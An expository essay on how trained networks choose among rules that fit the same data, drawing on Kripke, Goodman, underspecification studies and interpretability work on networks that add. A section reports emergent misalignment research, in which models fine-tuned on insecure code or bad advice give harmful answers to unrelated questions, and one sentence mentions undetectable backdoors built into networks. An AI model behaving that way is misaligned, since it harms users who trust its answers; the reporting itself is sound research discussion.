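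The learned rule also depends on the optimiser, which turns errors into changes of the weights. Suppose a network computes w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂, and in every training example the second input is twice the first and the right output equals the second. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, starts from zero and ends at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.8. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. A method that minimises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes ends at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. If the inputs are 5 and 0, the first solution gives 2 and the second gives 0.

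*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) shows that in some linear models, the choice between such measures of size determines whether training recovers the true rule exactly or learns nothing useful about it, even though every solution fits the training data. The frequency of weight updates had a smaller effect in experiments in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026). Networks that updated their weights after every 32 examples scored 2.25 percentage points higher on test data than networks that did so after every 2,048, although all of them had reached 100% on the training data. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimisers based on the kind of solution they produce.

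Barman and colleagues changed the bias of a network that adds. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76% of new sums of that size right and none with 21 or more digits. They then trained it with an extra signal that marked each digit's column. The signal contained no instructions for adding or carrying, but accuracy rose to 73% on sums with 21 or 22 digits and 34% with 23 or 24. The signal helped the model add longer numbers, but accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer, which suggests that the model hadn't learned a procedure that works at every length.

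The same bias can also push different networks towards different rules. Among the 270 small bracket classifiers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting, but made one- and three-layer networks more likely to just count brackets.

### Simplicity depends on the language

There is some evidence that all these biases favour simple rules, though it doesn't show that they work because the world follows simple rules. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network, an unexpectedly large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. A random search for weights that fit the training data perfectly would therefore often find one of those functions. Kripke's objection to simplicity doesn't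 arise here, because each hypothesis is clearly a function from inputs to outputs, but ranking the functions by simplicity is harder than it seems.

The classic example is "grue", the rival meaning that Lewis's theory excludes for "green". The American philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same evidence, but they imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before 2050.

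Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But we could also start with "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with those words would define a thing as green if someone examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

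Goodman's solution was to rely on words that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This explains why we prefer "green", but it gives a speaker of the other language no reason to switch. The small network has no history of using words, but its parts similarly favour some rules over others. If engineers built it around a unit that computes quus, it would need only a single weight to compute quus, but extra parts to compute plus.

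Computer scientists have tried to make simplicity exact by measuring the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Write K_U(f) for this length in bits when the programs are in the language U. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every function f,

K_V(f) ≤ K_U(f) + c

The constant c is the length of a translator, a program in V that runs programs written in U. Putting the translator in front of a U program gives a V program for the same function. Because c is the same for every f, the choice of language matters little for very complicated functions. But plus and quus both have short programs, so the choice can matter for them. Suppose plus takes 10 bits in U and quus takes 40. Quus could have the shorter program in V if the translators in the two directions total more than 30 bits, and translators between ordinary programming languages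 are far longer than that.

The best-developed use of program length is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). Its total loss exceeds that of any program of length ℓ by at most about ℓ bits, where giving the right answer a probability of one half adds one bit of loss. So if a program for addition is 100 bits long, Solomonoff induction would give the right sum a probability of one half or less at most about 100 times, however many sums it was given.

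Nobody can run the predictor, because no computer can work out, for every program, what it will eventually output. The guarantee also leaves open when the 100 failures will occur, so 68 + 57 could be one of them. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice of language can give the predictor any preferences about sequences up to a given length.

They respond by replacing simplicity with accessibility, which measures how short an instruction can be for a learner who already has certain information. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who has memorised the play, while someone else might need the whole text. They prove that a rival can do much better than their version of the predictor only if the rival's program contains information about the data that the learner lacked. This seems a good reason for a learner to use what is accessible to it. However, learners with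 different information can find different rules accessible, so the proof doesn't show that the data support the same rule for everyone.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

If training data leave the rule open, copies of a network trained on the same data might score equally well on inputs like those in training and differ on others. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same version of BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small final part that gave the answer. On new sentence pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on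 average.

A model can do fairly well on such pairs by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. McCoy and colleagues therefore used a second set of pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

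All the copies did badly on some sentences. When the first sentence was in the passive voice, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", every copy scored 4% or less on whether "The student stopped the doctor" follows. Even the best copies were far from mastering the grammar of the swapped pairs, so the results are better evidence that the copies relied on a shortcut to different degrees than that some learned the right rule and others a wrong one. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), reports that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut seem to compute similar things in their early layers and differ mainly in the final ones.

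D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that the problem affects many kinds of model. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. An illness with β = 0.5 and D = 4 and one with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both grow at 0.25 a day, so you can't tell them apart from early case counts. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and about 36% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plotted two forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D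 in the fitting procedure determined which forecast it produced.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so each model could use a different variant from the same cluster with little effect on its score for British patients. Scores varied much more for patients from other backgrounds, and a model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135). These models were linear, so the problem also occurs outside neural networks. Deep networks for images, language and medical records all showed similar variation when they were retrained with only small changes, such as a new random seed.

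D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and one image classifier had learned to rely on the marks. Here every copy of the network should make the same mistake, whereas underspecification makes copies differ. But agreement between copies doesn't prove that the data determined the rule, because a shared inductive bias may have determined it instead.

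More data from the same distribution would not necessarily narrow the choice of rules. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this point about language models in *Position*. They trained a small model on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which satisfy two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. Then they gave it beginnings such as abaa, which already break the second rule, and checked whether its completions still obeyed the first. Adding bb to abaa would obey it, giving three of each letter. Such beginnings never occur in the training distribution, so what a model does with them does not affect its training or test score, however many examples it sees.

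Reizinger and colleagues' model followed the first rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds. They then trained two more versions, adding a signal that encouraged the rule in one and discouraged it in the other. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, and the experiment supports this, because following the rule did not improve the ordinary test loss.

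Real text has few impossible beginnings but many extremely rare ones. Endless data would in principle settle how a model should continue the rare ones. But if a type of prompt occurs once in a million, giving the right continuation half the probability it should have adds only a millionth of a bit to a model's average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove that two models can have average losses this close while only one can learn a task from examples in its prompt. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to other artificial languages and compared several architectures, because architecture could affect which rule a model learns.

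### Narrow training with broad effects

A version of this problem arises when developers fine-tune a large model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on answers that contained insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "give harmful answers to everyone". Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result came out found it highly unexpected, which suggests that people expected the models to learn the narrow rule.

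Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that Soligo and colleagues have since compared the broad change with one confined to the task, and argued that the broad one is easier to produce. If so, the broad rule may be the simpler one for these models, even though the narrow rule is closer to what the examples have in common. The models already have ways of representing harmful behaviour in general, and strengthening those may be easier than tying them to a single subject.

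Li and colleagues' own results suggest that there are possibilities between a narrow rule and a universal one. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. For each of 822 test questions, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning questions. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful when this distance was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The original models showed almost no such pattern. The harmful behaviour spread well beyond the fine-tuning examples but weakened with distance from them.

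The correlation probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 questions, uses whichever layer of the model gave the best result, and relies on scores from another language model that correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, questions that allowed more freedom in answering also tended to be closer to the training data, which could explain part of the pattern.

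The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of harmful answers to general questions fell by about half on average. They also tested an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes a model's activations in nearly the same direction. For one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity score of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04, so they were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more harmful. Models that all look broadly misaligned may therefore have learned different things.

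An accidental feature of the data can have a similar effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples were enough to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but later traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length. After making the lengths comparable while preserving the answers' meaning, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

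## What a network's weights settle

A copy of a trained network gives us more information than Kripke's sceptic and the woman had. The weights and the arithmetic that combines them determine an output for every input the network accepts, so we can run the network on 68 + 57 to find out whether it gives 125 or 5.

Neural network researchers have better access to what they study than most scientists do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly, can compute its output for any input, and can change any part of it as precisely as they like. They compare these researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will. Researchers can also copy a network and reset it, so one test need not affect the next.

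For the small adding network with v = −10, the three weights work out to this formula:

output = a + b, if a is 56 or less
output = 560 + b − 9a, otherwise

For 68 and 57 this gives 5, as before. It also gives a definite answer for two numbers with three billion digits each, where the woman had no disposition to give any answer. The weights determine a single function, although infinitely many functions fit the training examples.

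### Programs and machines

Kripke considered machines as a reply to his sceptic, and he thought the word "machine" covered two things. One is a program, which is a piece of mathematics. The formula above is a program in this sense, so it has an answer for every pair of numbers and never wears out, but the sceptic can ask what makes a particular piece of silicon run this program and not another. The other is the silicon itself, which is finite and sometimes breaks.

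Kripke developed the argument in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) reconstructs from a transcript. He was arguing against the theory that the mind is a program running on the brain, but he meant his points about machines to apply to any computer. He began with machines that have a fixed amount of storage. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it reads them one column at a time from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a 1. It can't multiply numbers of every length, because the amount it has to store grows with their length.

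An ideal machine with unlimited storage could multiply any two numbers, but nobody can build one. Every real machine eventually breaks down, so its outputs also fit what Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. Kripke argued that we can't settle which function the machine computes by asking what it would output if nothing went wrong, because "going wrong" isn't a physical property of the machine. As Burgess puts it, a machine malfunctions only relative to a program. Suppose a chip overheats and gives 5 for 68 + 57. It has malfunctioned if its program was to add, but not if its program was to add when cool and give 5 when hot.

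The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes a passage from Kripke's book that makes the same point using the example of a programmer who wants to use the fact that wires melt and gears slip. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, reports a further argument from the philosopher Jeff Buechner. Buechner argues that we can't find out which program a machine runs by asking what it would have done without the malfunction, because we need to know the program to identify the malfunction.

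An engineer can inspect the chip's wiring to work out how it will respond to the next set of voltages, even one that nobody has tried. Nobody could predict the woman's responses as well. But the wiring doesn't show whether the chip should respond as it does, which was Kripke's question.

Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem the argument raises. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* concludes that it threatens the ordinary definition of a computer, while *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function and denies that the account is circular. A trained network is an easier case than the brain. Kripke accepted that a designer's intentions can settle which program a machine is supposed to run, but objected that nobody had designed the brain. A network comes as a file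 of weights with instructions for combining them. If one machine in a thousand gives a different output from the rest, engineers conclude that the machine is faulty, and the instructions justify that conclusion. A slightly weaker form of the reply therefore holds: given the weights and a specified arithmetic, there is exactly one function.

### Rounding, input limits and sampling

The arithmetic needs specifying because computers round numbers to fit a fixed format. In the common 32-bit format, an adding network with two weights of exactly 1 and no extra unit gives 16,777,216 for 16,777,216 + 1, because the format keeps only 24 significant binary digits and can't store 16,777,217. In bfloat16, a shorter format that many large networks use, the same network gives 256 for 256 + 1. The same weights therefore produce different functions in the two formats, and neither function is plus.

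Even the order of the steps can change the result. In the 32-bit format, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 is 16,777,216, but 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) is 16,777,218. Chips often split a long sum into parts and combine them in whatever order is fastest, so two machines with identical weights can give slightly different outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe experiments on networks as perfectly reproducible, which is true only if the experimenter also fixes details such as the order of addition. The rounding is correct by the standard of the number format, which prescribes it, but is an error by the standard of whole-number addition.

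Suppose a network accepts numbers of up to ten digits and gives no output for longer ones. A version of quus that differs from plus only on longer numbers agrees with plus on every input the network accepts, so the network's outputs can't show which one it computes. This resembles the problem Kripke's sceptic raises, but here it seems harmless, because the network's function has a limited domain and its answers for every pair in that domain fully specify it. "It computes plus" is then a convenient description that covers more numbers than the network can take.

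A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and separate software then chooses a token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the network the model, and the network and software together the system. Suppose the model gives 125 a probability of 97% after "68 + 57 =". If the software always chooses the most likely token, the system answers 125 every time. If the software draws at random according to the probabilities, the system will give another answer about three times in a hundred on average. The weights fix the probabilities in both cases, but whether the system answers 125 also depends on the software and, if it draws at random, on luck.

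### Can training supply the standard?

When the small network outputs 5 for 68 + 57, the machine has worked correctly, because its weights and the arithmetic it performs require that output. If the output is a mistake, the standard must come from somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes malfunctions, where a machine fails to carry out its program, from bugs, where a program fails to meet its specification. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that every so-called miscomputation is either a hardware problem or a programming error. Tucker (2018) instead treats miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction, different from a broken battery, for example. The small network does not fit comfortably into either of Dewhurst's categories, because its hardware works and no programmer wrote the faulty weight.

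The developer normally supplies a specification. The philosopher Raymond Turner points out that a specification works differently from a scientific theory. If a computer doesn't meet its specification, the buyer expects the manufacturer to supply a better computer, whereas a failed prediction counts against the theory that made it. A network can be judged in either way. The output 5 refutes a researcher's theory that the small network computes plus, but if an engineer ordered an adding machine, the same output shows that the network is defective.

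Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes it true that the engineer meant plus by "adding machine". That is the original problem about people, so networks add nothing to it. Ruth Millikan's theory of biological functions suggests how training itself might supply a standard, without anyone's intentions. On her view, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and this helped animals survive and reproduce. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Burgess holds instead that natural selection explains what a heart does but gives it no purpose.

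Millikan applied her theory to Kripke's problem in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). When a female hoverfly passes, a male turns through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye, which puts him on course to meet her. Females may never have crossed a male's eye at certain speeds. A rule that prescribes a different turn at those speeds fits every past flight, just as quus fits every past sum. Millikan answers that the exception did nothing to help earlier males catch females. The ordinary rule explains their success, so males have the function of following that rule.

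Training resembles natural selection because it changes weights in ways that have reduced error. By Millikan's reasoning, w₁ and w₂ settled at 1 because adding reduced the error, so the network's function is to add, and it fails to do so at 68 + 57. But the training history is finite, and a network that computed quus would have had the same errors throughout it. Feser reports that Buechner raises this objection about the brain, arguing that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value.

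Millikan's answer may rule out quus, because its second clause played no role in training. But it doesn't rule out "add numbers under 57", which has no unused clause and explains the low errors just as well. If that is the network's selected function, it sets no standard for 68 + 57, so 5 is neither right nor wrong. To conclude that the function is plus, we would have to argue that the more general explanation is better, which again relies on Lewis's appeal to natural properties.

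Even where training supplies a standard, it may not be the one the developers want. The skin-lesion classifier had lower error because it relied on doctors' ink marks. By the standard training supplies, it works properly when it classifies a harmless mole as dangerous because someone has drawn on it. Patients would rightly judge the classifier by what its developers were trying to build.

### Why nobody can run every input

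We can find out what a network does on a given input by running it, but each run covers only that input. For some tasks we can run every input. The month networks had 144 questions, and networks that add on a clock face with a hundred or so positions have only about ten thousand. We can't do this for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, the length of a short document. If there were a computer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe, and each had tested a billion billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10¹²⁰ inputs.

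Random testing can estimate how often a network fails. If a network passes a million tests drawn at random, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. Among 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs, that rate allows up to 3 × 10⁴⁶⁹³ failures. The estimate applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

### Proofs that cover every input

The formula for the small network covered infinitely many pairs of numbers without anyone having to run the network on them. Researchers have tried something similar for networks whose weights are harder to read. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and the networks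 got 99.92% of them right on average.

The aim was to prove a minimum accuracy for each network over all the sequences. Running every sequence through the network gives its exact accuracy but requires a very long calculation. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared how much calculation each needed with how close its guarantee came to the true accuracy. The table gives averages for four of them.

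| Strategy | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking those one by one | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs depend on knowing how the networks work. A transformer gives each number in the sequence a share of its attention and combines information about the numbers in those proportions. In these networks, a number gets on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the sequence is one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. If the other three are all 40s, the 50 gets nearly all the attention. The network then mostly copies whichever number has the most attention.

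The 95.3% guarantee relies on the output being a blend. For the sequence 12, 30, 50, 7, the proof uses simpler sequences, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7, that have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most three different numbers, all from the original. If the network answers 50 for all of these, it must also answer 50 for the original sequence. With 64 possible numbers, this reduces the cases to check from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³. The saving would be much greater for longer sequences, because each extra position no longer multiplies the number of cases by 64.

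To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues considered parts of the network separately and assumed the worst case for each. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 3 to the right answer's lead when the last number is small and subtracts 2 when it is large, and another part does the reverse. The lead is then always 1, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part counts −2 twice and shows only that the lead is at least −4. The researchers avoided some of this pessimism because they knew which parts barely vary with which numbers. That knowledge accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

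They also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully. Without any knowledge of the mechanism, we would need 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. The proof behind the 95.3% guarantee leaves about 16,000. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter.

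The guarantees also give some evidence of whether an explanation is faithful, that is, whether it matches the computation the network performs. One simplification replaces a 64 × 64 table of attention scores with what is in effect a single list, assuming that attention depends only on a number's size. Networks that fit this assumption better tended to get tighter guarantees from proofs of the same length. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the closeness of fit explained about 41% of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends such proofs for testing any mechanistic explanation, because an inaccurate explanation gives a weak guarantee and a needlessly complicated one gives a long proof.

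A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than ordinary ablation, which usually sets the parts that the explanation leaves out to zero or to a typical value. A proof has to allow for the most damaging values those parts could take on any input, so it can't ignore a unit just because the unit is inactive on familiar inputs.

The guarantees are still averages, so they leave room for a rule like quus. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the sequences, and the learned rule could depart from the intended one only on those. The method works with any exactly defined measure of performance, so a developer could give extra weight to rare inputs instead of treating all inputs as equally likely. But she would have to know which inputs to worry about and what the right answers are.

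It is also unclear how far the method will scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's components separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Their networks had only one layer, and errors could grow through the dozens of layers in a large language model.

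Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to a harder task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). Their networks learned group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face or combining two rearrangements of five objects. For the rearrangements, their explanation led to proofs that took about a third as long as checking every input. These proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee, which shows that an explanation can look convincing and still be too incomplete to support a useful proof. However, checking every input was feasible here too, and nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about a large language model.

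### Questions that are hard even with the weights

For some networks, deciding whether they compute plus is as hard as solving any puzzle we build into them. One such puzzle is to set 1,000 switches so that they meet every condition on a long list, where a typical condition is "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 41 is on". A single unit can check one condition by starting from 1, subtracting 1 for each part of the condition that holds, and passing on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its activation is then 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Another unit can add up these activations, and the sum is positive if any condition fails.

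In one kind of puzzle, the task is to set a row of switches so that they meet every condition on a list. For any such puzzle, one can build a network that treats the binary digits of its two inputs as switch settings, outputs 5 if they meet every condition, and otherwise adds the inputs correctly. This network computes addition if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Anyone can read the puzzle off the weights, and running the network on a given pair of numbers is quick. But computer scientists know of no method that solves every puzzle of this kind in a reasonable time, and most believe that none exists.

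In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied similar questions about circuits, such as which is the smallest part of a network that gives the same outputs as the whole on every input. They proved that many of these are intractable in this sense, and that many remain so even if an approximate answer would do. Some more modest questions are tractable. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that someone can build certain kinds of network with deliberate deviations that nobody can find efficiently, even with all the weights.

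These results concern the worst case, and training may rarely produce anything like the puzzle network. Programs routinely solve many large puzzles of this kind because the puzzles that come up in practice tend to have structure the programs can use. Trained networks may also have usable structure, but a researcher has to find it in each network and can't assume it is there just because the weights are available.

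## What networks that add have learned

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112. When a sum reaches 113, the clock starts again from 0, so 68 + 57 gives 125 − 113 = 12. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest. Researchers can run the network on every pair to establish which function it computes, but this leaves its procedure in doubt.

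### Adding with angles

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found gives each number a the angle w × a, where

w = 2πk / 113

Here 2π is a full turn and k is a whole number. Going once round the clock, from 0 to 113, takes exactly k full turns, so 0 and 113 get the same angle. The network stores each angle as the two coordinates of a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the coordinates of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

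cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. Finally, each candidate answer c gets a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer gets the highest score because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

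The main network relied on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sum 68 + 57 shows how this works with k = 14. Leaving out full turns, 68 is at 152.9° and 57 is at 22.3°. Their coordinates are (−0.8904, 0.4552) and (0.9252, 0.3795), and the identities give (−0.997, 0.083), which is the point at 175.2°. The number 12 is also at 175.2°, so it scores 1. But 4 and 20 are only 3.2° away and score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. The other four circles solve this problem. On the circle for k = 35, for example, 4 and 20 are almost opposite 12. Adding the scores from all five circles with equal weight gives 5 for 12 and about 1.4 for each of the other two.

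Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines for a single value of k. When the researchers replaced those units' activations with values from the formulas, accuracy did not change. The network got noticeably worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output scores, but slightly better when they removed everything except those five, which suggests that the rest was noise.

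The same network's first procedure was to memorise the training examples, which it did over about 1,400 passes through the data, and it did badly on new pairs. The trigonometric procedure formed over the next 8,000 passes, while the scores on new pairs hardly moved. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Both procedures fit the training examples, and the networks didn't switch without weight decay or a similar pressure towards small weights.

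### Clocks and pizzas

This procedure is now known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different procedure, called the pizza. Both procedures start by placing the numbers on circles. The clock then multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. The pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which only requires averaging.

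A clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. Each hour is 30°, so 1 and 5 are at 30° and 150°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 90°. The midpoint of 2 and 4, which also add up to 6, lies in the same direction. The numbers 7 and 11 add up to 18, which is also 6 on the clock, and their midpoint is on the same line through the centre but on the other side. The network can therefore find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

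This method has a weakness. The sums 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but each adds two numbers on opposite sides of the clock, so all three midpoints are at the centre. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The formulas for the scores show the effect:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points on the circle. A pizza network can still get every answer right, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. In one such network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles together gave 91.4%. But the network favours the right answer less strongly for some pairs than for others, which distinguishes it from a clock network that gives the same answers. When Zhong and colleagues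 isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

They also found that a network's architecture largely determines which of the two it learns. They trained networks on the same task with an attention setting that ranged from 0, where attention treats all inputs alike, to 1, where it works normally. Networks with low settings mostly learned the pizza and networks with high settings mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher setting before they switched.

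Many networks learned neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles clear enough to count. Zhong and colleagues found that some of the others had arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, but left analysis of those networks for later work.

### Attempts at a single account

Several researchers have looked for one description that covers all these cases. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the clock to study other operations, such as combining rearrangements of objects. The idea is to treat each item as a transformation and carry out one transformation after the other. The clock is the special case in which the transformations are rotations of a circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that one abstract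 algorithm underlies the different solutions. It also reviews evidence that seems to contradict this, such as the finding that simple networks without attention used every available frequency while transformers used far fewer.

Both views may be right. The clock and the pizza both fit a description in which the network places numbers on several circles and picks the answer that does best across all of them. But this description leaves out the pizza's difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and predicting which sums a damaged pizza network would get wrong requires knowing about that difficulty.

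Apparent differences can also come from the researcher's tools. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had looked much messier than networks that add, because their internal numbers seemed to involve every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier work had used a form of analysis suited to addition. A form suited to multiplication shows a few clear frequencies, and the network appears to turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. For example, the first six powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, 5, which matches 2 × 6 = 12 modulo 7. The trigonometric identities also turned up in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026).

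### Four accounts of ordinary addition

Ordinary addition has no largest sum, so nobody can check every case. Language models also learn it differently, from text that happens to contain sums. Four groups of researchers have studied how these models add, all using short numbers, which many models read as a single token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for example, has one token for each number from 0 to 999.

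Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". They found that about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough for nearly all of the models' arithmetic performance. Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when both numbers are odd, or when one number is in a certain range. One such unit isn't enough to determine an answer, but several together can be. For 68 + 57, if one unit raised the scores of numbers from 121 to 129 and another raised the scores of numbers ending in 5, only 125 would be raised by both.

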